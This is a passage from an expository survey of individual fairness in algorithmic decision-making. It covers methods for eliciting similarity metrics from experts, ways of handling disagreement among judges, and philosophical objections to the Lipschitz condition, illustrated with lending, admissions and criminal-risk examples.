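In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) developed a procedure for questioning an expert, whom she calls a human fairness arbiter. The arbiter knows the field, has no explicit biases and can recognise who is similar to whom, but does not have to explain why. Few people can give consistent numerical distances, so most of the questions are comparisons, such as whether one applicant is more like a second applicant or a third.

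The procedure relies on the fact that underestimating a distance is safe. If the estimates are never too high, a classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under them also satisfies it under the true metric. Ilvento gets such estimates by choosing a reference person r and setting

estimated distance between x and y = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

By the triangle inequality, the difference between x's and y's distances from r never exceeds d(x, y). The program uses the arbiter's comparisons to sort everyone by distance from r. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for the first and last people in the list. If these differ by more than a tolerance α, the program splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise, it assigns the first person's distance to everyone in that part of the list. This rounding can push the estimate of d(x, y) above its true value by at most α.

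For 1,000 people, the number of numerical answers grows only with the larger of 1/α and the logarithm of 1,000. But sorting the people requires roughly 10,000 comparisons, which would take the arbiter about 28 hours at ten seconds each.

A single reference person can also lose a lot of information. Suppose the arbiter judges the six-person example by the earlier metric, with a weight of 0.75 on education, 0.25 on job type and 0 on race:

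| Pair | True distance | Estimate with A as reference | Larger estimate from A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and F | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B and F | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C and F are equally far from A, so an estimate based on A alone would require the lender to treat someone with a high-school diploma exactly like someone with a master's degree. Adding C as a second reference person and taking the larger estimate corrects this, but B and F still appear too close. Ilvento shows that choosing reference people at random works well when people are densely packed. If either person in a pair is within γ of a reference person, the estimate is at most 2γ too low, but unusual applicants are less likely to have a reference person nearby.

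To extend the metric to new applicants, Ilvento assumes that a program can learn from people's records whether they are within a given distance of a reference person. She makes no other assumption about the metric's form, so it need not be a sum over attributes, as the overlap distance is.

Her main results also assume a single arbiter, or several who all agree, whose answers are consistent and never change. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numerical answers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide, but it does not reconcile arbiters with different views of fairness. If an arbiter has an unconscious prejudice, the metric will reproduce that prejudice.

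### Learning from comparable people

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, start from examples of people who are comparable for the task. Their methods, FACE and EXPLORE, learn a Mahalanobis distance, which weights combinations of attributes as well as single ones. (The distance in LFR, by Zemel and colleagues, weights only single attributes.) For two attributes on which people differ by Δ₁ and Δ₂, it is

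d² = w₁ × Δ₁² + w₂ × Δ₂² + 2 × w₁₂ × Δ₁ × Δ₂

The last term allows a difference on one attribute to offset a difference on the other. For example, the young, obese person and the old, fit one have about the same risk of a stroke. If they differ by −1 on age and +1 on weight, in suitable units, and all three weights are 1, then d² = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The Euclidean distance between them is 1.41.

A Mahalanobis distance cannot fully handle the two cultures, though. If minority membership and finance are coded as 1, and majority membership and engineering as 0, then with the same weights a minority engineering student is at distance 0 from a majority finance student, as Dwork and colleagues intended. But a minority finance student is at distance 2 from a majority engineering student, although both come from the less talented part of their group. Setting both distances to 0 would make every distance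 0, so the data would need an extra column for the combination of group and subject.

FACE takes groups of comparable people as input and learns to ignore whatever varies within them. If judges say that A and D are comparable, it learns to ignore race. The method assumes that people in the same group differ only in irrelevant ways, so if a careless judge also grouped A with C, FACE would also learn to ignore education.

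EXPLORE uses pairs that judges have labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that a pair at distance d is labelled "comparable" with probability 2 / (1 + exp(d²)), which is 100 per cent at distance 0 and 54 per cent at distance 1, and it finds the weights that make the observed labels most likely. Because it treats labels as partly random, it can tolerate occasional mistakes, but a prejudice that most judges share would look like real information about the distance.

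For *Adult*, Mukherjee and colleagues derived the pairs from people's incomes rather than from human judgements, so the results do not test whether human judgement can supply a metric. The learned distance may also reflect unfairness in the incomes, as value-difference measures do.

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked twenty Americans who said they had served on a jury to rate how likely each of 200 defendants was to reoffend within two years. The researchers assumed that defendants with similar ratings were similar, learned Mahalanobis distances from 140 defendants and tested the distances on the other 60. The learned distances were only slightly better than Euclidean distance for predicting ratings from the five nearest neighbours, but clearly better for identifying which of two defendants was more like a third.

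Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using COMPAS risk scores instead of the jurors' ratings. The table gives the share of comparisons each distance got wrong. Raising the minimum gap between scores leaves only the clearer comparisons.

| Minimum gap setting | Euclidean distance | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 40% | 37% |
| 4 | 35% | 30% |
| 6 | 31% | 29% |

The improvement is 2 to 5 percentage points, which they describe as a large margin, but each figure has a margin of error of about 3 to 6 points. On this evidence, a learned metric offers little over an off-the-shelf distance.

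The jurors also disagreed about how the risk of reoffending should affect bail. Among defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, one juror granted bail to 76.5 per cent and another to none. Even people who agreed on which defendants pose a similar risk might therefore disagree about which ones deserve similar treatment.

### Fairness without learning the metric

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum do not try to reconstruct the metric. Experts give distances for a random sample of pairs, and the classifier has to be fair on average over many chosen sets of pairs. If f(x) is the prediction for person x, each set S must satisfy

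average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ

where τ is a small tolerance. A set could contain, for example, all pairs of a Black and a white applicant who both have a degree and a steady job. Kim and colleagues show why broad sets are not enough. If one racial group has better credit on average, the average distance between the groups is large, and a lender could favour unqualified members of that group over qualified members of the other. They therefore recommend a large collection of overlapping sets, such as all those that a short decision tree can pick out.

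The number of distances the experts must provide grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so a large collection is practical. A set that covers 1 per cent of the sampled pairs requires about ten times as many distances as one that covers 10 per cent, and halving τ requires about four times as many.

The method makes no assumption about the metric's form. The experts may use information that the lender does not have, which a nearest-neighbour search in the lender's own data cannot use. The experts' answers can vary, as long as they are right on average. Opposite errors by different experts cancel out, but a bias they share does not.

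The drawback is that the guarantee covers only averages. If the lender refuses A and accepts D, the difference of 1 between their chances adds only 0.001 to the average over 1,000 pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that many pairs still get some individual protection when a set's average distance is small. If that average is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, the predictions for at least half the pairs differ by at most 0.1 more than the distance. For at least 90 per cent of pairs, they differ by at most 0.5 more than the distance, which is a quarter of the range of predictions (−1 to 1).

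### When the judges disagree

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) use no metric in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* and let judges contradict one another. For each pair of people, a judge can require equal treatment, require that one person do at least as well as the other, or require nothing. They then look for the most accurate classifier that keeps violations low, weighting each violation by the share of judges who object to it.

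Suppose one applicant has an 80 per cent chance of a loan and another has 50 per cent, and 30 per cent of the judges think the second should do at least as well as the first. If the rules allow a gap of 10 points, the excess is 20 points, and weighting it by the share of judges gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. This weighting lets the majority's views dominate, so an injustice that only a few judges recognise, perhaps because they belong to the group that suffers it, counts for little.

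Jung and colleagues collected judgements on COMPAS defendants from 43 people, who varied widely in what they considered fair and in how much their demands conflicted with accurate prediction. A small fraction of the demands caused most of the conflict. The experiment treated each person as the only judge, so it shows how much people differ but not how well the weighting reconciles their judgements.

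Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, who designed iFair, also collect judgements about pairs. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), they argue that it is easier for experts to say whether two people are equally deserving than how similar they are. They ask experts to judge only a small sample of the training data, and regard the judgements as subjective and noisy. They accept that combining many judgements reduces this problem but does not guarantee a fair result.

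*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah 2026) calculates how much more a decision-maker may have to change its scores to satisfy communities that disagree. Members of each community say which people are similar and, separately, how large a gap in scores between them is acceptable. Suppose that four applicants have a 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent chance of a loan. One community wants the first two, and the last two, to be within 17 points of each other. Another wants the middle two to be within 17 points. A lender can satisfy either community without changing anyone's chance by more than about 8 points. To satisfy both, it has to change the chances to about 25, 42, 58 and 75 per cent, which moves the first and last applicants by 25 points each.

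This is the worst case for four people. With n people, satisfying every standard at once can require changes up to n − 1 times as large as the most demanding standard requires by itself. Giving each community its own metric avoids the conflict, but then no rule covers pairs from different communities. As Shah points out, a lender could refuse everyone in one community and accept everyone in another without breaking any of the rules.

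### A metric from comparisons alone

The latest descendant of Ilvento's method needs no numerical answers. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, experts say only whether person i is more like j or k, and they may make mistakes. The closer the contest, the more mistakes the model expects:

probability of answering "j" = exp(d²(i, k)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k)))

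In the model, experts choose j 73 per cent of the time if the squared distances are 1 to j and 2 to k. A program roughly estimates a Mahalanobis distance from the experts' answers, then adjusts it step by step to fit them better. The paper proves that the estimate approaches the true distance as the numbers of people and steps grow, if the experts follow the model.

If experts made no errors when judging whether person j or person k is closer to person i, their answers would reveal only the order of the distances. That is enough to find nearest neighbours, but the Lipschitz condition also needs a scale. Errors help to set this scale, because experts who often disagree about j and k must find them almost equally close to i. The scale measures how easily experts can tell people apart, so somebody still has to decide how large a difference in treatment a given distance justifies.

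In experiments on two artificial and three real datasets, classifiers trained with the estimated metric were almost equally fair under the true one, with differences of 0.14 to 0.60 per cent on the fairness measure. But the researchers generated the true metrics at random and simulated all the answers. The artificial datasets had 120 people each, and including half of all possible comparisons required about 840,000 answers, more than any panel could provide. Real experts may also share biases that the model treats as part of the true metric.

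### Applicants as judges

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating program trained on *German Credit*. Each participant chose the attributes on which the program should not discriminate, a fairness measure for each attribute and the most unfairness they would accept. The analysis covers 26 people. The participants' choices of attributes suggest how hard it would be to agree on a distance, though they did not build one.

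Participants chose about six attributes each on average. The most common choices were gender and foreign-worker status (21 people each), age (20) and having a telephone (15). Credit amount was the only one of the 20 attributes that nobody chose. If choosing an attribute meant giving it a weight of 0 in the metric, a majority vote would remove the four most common choices, while letting any one person remove an attribute would leave only credit amount.

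The participants also wanted different kinds of fairness for different attributes, and 20 of the 26 used more than one measure. The most popular measure, with 31 of the 128 choices, was counterfactual fairness, which Luo and colleagues define as giving a person the same result when the attribute changes and everything else stays the same. Participants chose consistency 18 times and never chose statistical parity. They usually tolerated little unfairness. For example, those who chose counterfactual fairness for age accepted an average of 6 per cent. Ten participants changed their priorities during the session, which violates Ilvento's assumption that judges do not change their minds.

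Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people but left four out of this analysis because those four cared about which information the program used, rather than whom its results disadvantaged. They wanted decisions based on whether applicants could afford the loan, which is arguably the closest anyone in the study came to saying what makes two loan applicants similar.

Another study, *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), tests proposed similarity functions by showing crowdworkers two defendants whom a function rates as highly similar but who received very different risk scores. Each worker sees only the features that one function uses and judges whether the different scores are fair. If workers often find them fair, the function has probably rated unlike people as similar. The method can help to decide which features to leave out, but its results depend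 on the workers' own prejudices about defendants.

The Individual Consistency eXplorer (ICX), a 2025 dashboard from Waller and colleagues, lets users choose the distance. They can also upload their own data and group attribute values into categories, according to PyPI. Someone examining A's refusal could leave race out, or make the step from high school to a bachelor's degree larger than the step from a bachelor's to a master's. With an off-the-shelf distance, they would have to change the data to do either. But ICX provides no way to settle a disagreement between users who choose different distances, and a lender could keep adjusting the settings until its decisions looked consistent.

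Dwork and colleagues similarly suggested that each user of an online service could choose from a menu of metrics that protect different attributes. They were unsure whether applying different metrics to different users made sense. If A chooses a metric that ignores race and D chooses one that does not, the two metrics give different distances between A and D. Using the smaller distance satisfies both metrics, but then whoever chooses the strictest metric sets the rule for everyone they are compared with.

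## Whether similar treatment is enough for fairness

Even with a metric that everyone accepted, a lender that satisfied the Lipschitz condition might still treat people unfairly. Some researchers think otherwise, because they regard individual fairness as the definition of fairness. As Fleisher reconstructs it, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fairness means that similar people receive similar treatment.
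2. The Lipschitz condition states this principle precisely.
3. Group measures protect groups rather than the people in them, so they miss unfairness that the condition forbids, such as choosing a minority's candidates at random.
4. The condition is therefore the correct definition of fairness and should take priority over group measures.

The argument has some intuitive appeal. Fleisher imagines two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom has a wealthier family. The metric ignores wealth and puts them 0.01 apart, but a program trained on past admissions scores them 0.9 and 0.7. Nothing seems to justify the gap, and the condition correctly forbids it. Fleisher objects that other decisions satisfy the condition and are still unfair.

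### Equally bad treatment

In the first of Fleisher's counterexamples, Universal Rejection, a college's program recommends rejecting every applicant. Similar applicants get the same result because everyone does, yet those who would have succeeded at college can rightly complain of unfairness. In the second, High Risk, a program scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, in a way that satisfies the condition. Its makers then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between scores do not change, so the condition still holds, but every defendant now looks more dangerous. Any arbitrary change that makes things equally worse for everyone produces another counterexample.

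A better metric would not help, because Universal Rejection satisfies the condition under every metric, and High Risk satisfies it under any metric for which the original scores did. The nearest-neighbour test doesn't detect either case. Universal Rejection has a perfect consistency score, and the increase in High Risk leaves the score unchanged because each person's prediction rises by as much as their neighbours' average.

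Defenders could reply that these decisions are unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher doubts that the concepts can be separated so easily, since on Rawls's influential view justice is fairness, and many accounts of fairness require treatment that people could not reasonably reject. Nobody would correct a rejected applicant for calling the decision unfair. A definition of fairness that ignored such cases would also be less useful to anyone trying to make programs more ethical.

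The dispute depends partly on whether fairness is always a matter of comparison. Ben-David and colleagues argue that it should be, and on that view Universal Rejection is not unfair, because no applicant did better than any other. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) instead compares each decision with the one an auditor would have made. The auditor's rule might be that anyone who has cleared their debts and owns reasonably valuable collateral must get a loan. A bank that refused everyone would break this rule whenever it turned down such a person.

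The same paper proves that if the bank's decisions are always within ε of the auditor's, and the auditor treats similar people within δ of each other, then the bank treats similar people within 2ε + δ of each other. Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The auditor's chances for two similar applicants can differ by 0.05, and the bank can raise the higher chance by 0.1 and lower the other by 0.1, so the bank's chances can differ by up to 0.25. Agreeing with a consistent auditor therefore guarantees a looser form of individual fairness. Universal Rejection shows that individual fairness does not guarantee agreement with the auditor.

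Similar treatment may not be necessary for fairness. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid sharp legal cutoffs, such as a minimum driving age. This is a problem for the Lipschitz condition, which rules out credit-score cutoffs for the same reason. A cutoff would barely lower the consistency score, however, because few people are close enough to it to have neighbours on the other side.

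### Hurting one group without breaking the condition

Räz points out that Universal Rejection need not be discrimination, since it does not single out any group, and that it is useless to a college that needs students. But he proves that a program can satisfy the condition and still put one group at a disadvantage.

His method starts with scores that satisfy the condition and changes them by a formula that never moves two scores further apart, so the new scores satisfy it too. The simplest such change lowers every score by the same amount. This hurts a group if many of its members were just above a fixed cutoff, although anyone who shifted the scores would probably move the cutoff as well. A more targeted change, which Räz calls folding, reverses the scores between two values t and t′:

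- a score x below t stays the same
- a score x from t to t′ becomes 2t − x
- a score x above t′ becomes x − 2 × (t′ − t)

Suppose a firm has five applicants from each of two groups, and a person's score is their chance of an interview. The firm folds the range from 0.5 to 0.6:

| Group | Original chances | Average | New chances, in the same order | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30, 52, 54, 56, 58% | 50% | 30, 48, 46, 44, 42% | 42% |
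| Second | 42, 44, 46, 48, 70% | 50% | 42, 44, 46, 48, 50% | 46% |

Both groups started with an average chance of 50 per cent, but now the first group is 4 percentage points behind. The order of its four members in the folded range has reversed, so the firm is now more likely to interview the weaker ones. The second group's order hasn't changed. Räz notes that a fold can produce the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues had used to argue against relying on statistical parity.

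The nearest-neighbour test does not detect the fold either. With similarity measured by the original scores and k = 1, the consistency score rises from 0.960 to 0.964. The pairwise version cannot fall after a change like this, because no two people's chances move further apart.

Folding has drawbacks for the firm. The best applicant in the second group drops from 70 to 50 per cent, and a check of statistical parity would reveal the gap between the groups. Folding also works only if the groups' scores have different distributions. Räz thinks a milder change is more likely to happen by accident, for instance when someone sorts people into risk bands. This change gives everyone from 0.4 to 0.5 a score of 0.4 and lowers all higher scores by 0.1. It hurts a group with many members between 0.4 and 0.5, and checking whether the order of scores has reversed would not reveal it.

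A stricter condition would block some of these changes. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, states the reverse requirement, that two people's treatment must differ by at least the distance between them, and considers it as well motivated as the original. If the distance is the difference between people's original scores, the two requirements together forbid folding, flattening and Universal Rejection. But they still allow High Risk. They even allow a complete reversal, in which a 30 per cent chance becomes 70 per cent and vice versa, because every difference stays the same size.

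### When the data distinguish everyone

The condition can also rule out almost nothing when the data are very detailed. Räz's extreme case, a metric that puts any two different people at distance 1, allows any decision. He also considers a more reasonable metric, under which people are alike if they have exactly the same probability of, say, defaulting on a loan. With detailed records, hardly any two people share the same probability, so the metric would allow a lender to accept an applicant with a default risk of 4.01 per cent and refuse one with a risk of 4.02 per cent.

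The obvious remedy is a graded metric that puts these two applicants very close together. Räz replies that a graded metric can still heavily weight details that distinguish individuals, and the more weight those details have, the more freedom the lender has. This is a good reason to leave irrelevant details out of the metric, but it is not an objection to a metric that already leaves them out.

Irrelevant details affect nearest neighbours differently. Suppose a lender adds 100 random yes-or-no attributes to the three in the six-person example and measures distance by counting mismatches. Any two people will differ on 50 of the new attributes, give or take 5, while the original three can add at most 3 to the distance. The test still finds k neighbours for everyone, but chance mostly determines who they are.

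### Moral judgements behind the metric

Fleisher's next objection uses two universities. In Discriminatory Admissions, a university wants students who will graduate, get good grades, add to its reputation and find jobs. Its program learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants to Black applicants with equivalent records. The program is accurate because racism at the university and in the job market makes it harder for Black students to succeed. In Affirmative Action, another university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and Black students typically have less access to test preparation. Its program learns to admit more Black applicants. Under a suitable metric for this university, a white applicant who scored 1400 is close to a Black applicant who scored 1250.

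Both universities can satisfy the condition with a metric that takes race into account. Fleisher thinks the second policy is clearly better than the first, even if one opposes affirmative action, but similarity does not explain why. Somebody first has to decide when race may count, which is a judgement about fairness. The condition is therefore circular as a definition of fairness. Philosophers have long made the same objection to the maxim of treating like cases alike.

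The objection applies equally to nearest neighbours, since finding them also requires a distance. It's easier to overlook with nearest neighbours because software with a default distance will run even if nobody has considered which differences should matter.

Fleisher discusses a promising reply, which gives up the claim that the condition defines fairness but keeps a role for the metric. The metric records people's moral judgements, and the condition then identifies decisions that conflict with them. This is useful because people may be able to judge some pairs of applicants but could never check every decision a bank makes. The circularity does not matter for this purpose, because the condition is no longer meant to define fairness.

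The reply depends on the quality of the judgements. Fleisher objects to learning metrics from people because a large panel cancels out random errors but not shared prejudices. Suppose two applicants should be 0.3 apart. Each judge's answer is typically off by 0.1 in a random direction, and a shared prejudice adds 0.1 to every answer. With 100 judges, the random error in the average shrinks to about 0.01, but the average is still about 0.4.

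Moral philosophy also relies on people's intuitions, as Fleisher acknowledges, but philosophers check them against principles and theories and revise whichever seems wrong. He recommends checking learned metrics too, by using them alongside group measures, which can reveal bias that is visible only across many decisions. This objection applies to the nearest-neighbour test only if the distance comes from human judgements. An off-the-shelf distance avoids the panel's prejudices but can still reflect distortions in the records.

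### Values that do not fit on one scale

Fleisher's remaining objection is that some tasks have no accurate metric. In the example Hard Admissions Choice, a college wants to promote student success, intellectual achievement, diversity and a supportive community. Bridget and Claire both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the committee cannot decide between them. Then Claire retakes the SAT and scores 1320. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should decide the choice in Claire's favour, but the committee could reasonably remain undecided.

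To show why this is a problem for a metric, Fleisher adds Alice, an ideal applicant. The committee cannot choose between Bridget and Claire, so he takes them to be equally far from Alice. It still cannot choose after Claire's score improves, so Bridget and the improved Claire must be equally far from Alice too. But the improved Claire is clearly closer to the ideal than she was before:

- d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire)
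- d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, improved Claire)
- d(Alice, improved Claire) < d(Alice, Claire)

No three numbers can satisfy all of these. Fleisher concludes that the college's values have no common measure (they are "incommensurable") and that a metric cannot combine them accurately.

The argument's weak step is assuming that two people are equally far from the ideal if we can't choose between them. A metric measures how alike people are and doesn't have to rank them. It could put Claire 0.01 from her improved self and Bridget 0.05 from both, and the college could then give all three the same chance. It is harder to answer Fleisher's broader point that a committee may have no basis for deciding whether a charity volunteer is 0.05 or 0.5 away from the winner of a science competition.

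Nearest neighbours require only the order of the distances, so this objection applies less to them, but the committee would still have to say whether Bridget or Claire is more like Alice. Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial order, which can leave some comparisons undecided but does not show how large the differences are. Statistical parity avoids the problem because it requires only people's groups and outcomes.

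Despite all four objections, Fleisher still sees individual fairness as a useful tool. A clear violation is evidence of unfairness, and satisfying the condition is some evidence of fairness, though other evidence can override it. He thinks people should normally use it together with group measures.

### Individual fairness, group fairness and individual justice

Many researchers expect combining individual and group fairness to involve a trade-off. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two do not conflict in principle. He imagines an employer who corrects a program that favours men. A rejected man then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. His complaint assumes that the same qualifications mean the same thing for men and women. If the women had to overcome more obstacles to earn those qualifications,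 they may be the stronger candidates.

Binns therefore thinks that the choice of measure should depend on why the groups differ:

| Reason for the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Metric that uses the original scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social conditions | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Equal calibration means that predictions are equally reliable for each group. For example, if a bank estimates that some men and some women have a 70 per cent chance of repaying, about 70 per cent of each should repay. Measures in the same row rest on the same view of society, and the real conflict is between measures in different rows. Adjusting the metric, for instance by adding 100 points to a disadvantaged group's SAT scores, makes it easier to satisfy individual fairness and statistical parity at once.

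This resolves the conflict only if people can agree on why the groups differ, and there may be more than one reason. Suppose the gap is 200 points, half from disadvantage and half from choice. Adjusting the metric by 100 points for the disadvantage leaves the groups 100 points apart, so individual fairness and statistical parity may still require different decisions. Binns accepts that agreeing on the causes is difficult, both empirically and politically. He adds that people may question whether the organisation should have the power to make such decisions by algorithm at all.

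He contrasts both kinds of fairness with individual justice, the idea that each case deserves a decision on its own merits, without generalising from other people. Individual fairness differs because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so in effect it generalises about very small groups. The SAT adjustment would add 100 points even for a member of the disadvantaged group whose parents had paid for a private tutor. A human reviewer could notice the tutor, or take account of an illness that isn't in the data.

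Räz disputes Binns's distinction between individual fairness and individual justice, arguing that individual fairness can become a kind of individualised justice when the data distinguish every individual. But in his example, the fairness condition allows any treatment, including an arbitrary refusal. Individual justice requires someone to consider the merits of each case, so the distinction still holds. It is even clearer for the nearest-neighbour test, which assesses each decision by what happened to other people.

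### Comparing groups instead of individuals

Eva would abandon similarity between individuals altogether. His example is a program that predicts who will like the next James Bond film. Checking its fairness requires knowing which viewers are alike in this respect. A second program could find the traits that best predict people's tastes, but then its own fairness is in question, and checking that with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Several programs may also be equally accurate while relying on different traits, so they would produce different metrics with no principled way to choose between them.

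Letting people choose their own metric, as Dwork and colleagues suggested, does not solve this problem. Eva imagines someone from an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations and picks a metric that cannot detect racial bias. That choice would not make biased treatment fair. He also endorses Fleisher's objections about prejudiced judges and prior moral judgements.

His alternative is base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average predictions to equal the gap between their actual rates of the outcome. In *Adult*, the share of people with high incomes is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women, so their average predictions should differ by the same amount. The part of the rule that forbids a larger gap is a Lipschitz condition for groups, with the distance between two groups defined as the difference in their actual rates.

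Eva compares the two rules on six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and colleagues hoped to prevent. He finds that his own rule, base rate tracking, does at least as well when combined with other group measures. By itself, it can miss one of the six, the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose one applicant has a 10 per cent risk of default, another in the same group has a 90 per cent risk, and the program swaps their scores. Their average score is still 50 per cent, so base rate tracking does not detect the swap. Eva replies that comparing error rates between groups would reveal the problem if many people's scores were swapped.

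That helps a single victim less. In a group of 1,000, one swap changes the overall error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Eva may be right that the swap is not unfair to the group, but it is unfair to the applicant who lost the loan, and individual fairness was supposed to detect that.

Using base rates involves a moral judgement too. If women earn less because of discrimination, base rate tracking still requires predicting lower incomes for them. Eva answers that predictions can be fair even when they describe unfair facts, and that a decision-maker can give the disadvantaged group preferential treatment. But someone still has to decide how much preference is fair, which is much like deciding how far to adjust a metric.

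Eva's criticism of the metric applies to both the Lipschitz condition and the nearest-neighbour test. However, he asks for a principled general procedure that would produce the right metric for every prediction task, and a regulator could defend a metric for mortgages without having one for every other task.

### Evidence and the direction of unfairness

The applicant in Eva's example, A, would want to prove that the swap was unfair, and individual measures have an advantage here. Ben-David and colleagues consider finite evidence essential to any individual notion of fairness, and the Lipschitz condition provides it. A needs only to point to D, the distance between the two of them, and each one's chance of a loan.

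Violations of the nearest-neighbour test take more evidence to prove. A can point to five neighbours who got loans, but must check everyone else in the data to show that no one is nearer. Proving that the overall consistency score is low can take far more evidence. Each person's gap is at most 1, so proving a score below 0.9 among 10,000 applicants requires showing gaps for more than 1,000 people. With 100,000 applicants, it requires more than 10,000.

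Ben-David and colleagues also want unfairness to have a direction, for instance by ranking the possible decisions from worse to better. Neither test has a direction, so neither shows whether the lender wronged A or favoured D.

*FairSight* (2019), a tool for examining rankings, adds a sign to its nearest-neighbour measure to show whether someone ranks above or below similar people. If we do the same in the six-person example with k = 5, A's gap is −1 and everyone else's is +0.2. The average gap is 0, which hides the problem, but the individual gaps show that only A did worse than their neighbours. Ben-David and colleagues similarly propose measuring how harm is distributed between subgroups while keeping the evidence for each individual.

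It is harder to define which outcome is better when people want different things. Kim and colleagues show that the Lipschitz condition can then leave the people it is meant to protect with outcomes they like less. For example, two similar borrowers may prefer different kinds of mortgage, but the condition requires the bank to give them similar odds of each. They discuss envy-freeness as a natural alternative, which allows different outcomes as long as nobody would prefer someone else's.

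### Why a public metric might still be worth having

Dwork and colleagues can accept much of this criticism and still defend the metric as a way to make moral judgements public. If a university announces that a white applicant with an SAT score of 1400 is similar to a Black applicant with 1250, people can dispute the 150 points. They can ask the university for its reasons, propose another number and calculate whose chances would change. The same preference is much harder to dispute when a program has learned it from old admissions records. This defence concedes that the moral judgement comes before the metric, so Fleisher's charge of circularity does not defeat it.

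Räz agrees that making such choices explicit is valuable, but asks why they should be expressed as distances. A rule about the order of applicants, or about rates in different groups, would also show what the people who wrote it consider fair. In an earlier version of his paper, Räz described an ideal he called Leibniz fairness, in which people work out the fair chance of each outcome for every individual. This would prevent tricks like folding, but people would have to redo the work whenever someone new applied. A metric is more practical because it can cover new applicants, though it is easier to manipulate.

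This defence is much weaker for a default distance over whatever columns are in the data. In the six-person example, counting mismatches gives a difference in race the same weight as the difference between a high-school diploma and a master's degree. Few people would defend that in public, and probably nobody chose it on purpose. Distances from standardising would be just as hard to defend, because they grow as a category gets rarer.

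Researchers could begin to build a public metric by publishing these distances and inviting objections, as long as someone is willing to defend the weights or change them. If they publish only a consistency score, readers cannot meaningfully object, because they cannot tell which differences between people count as important.
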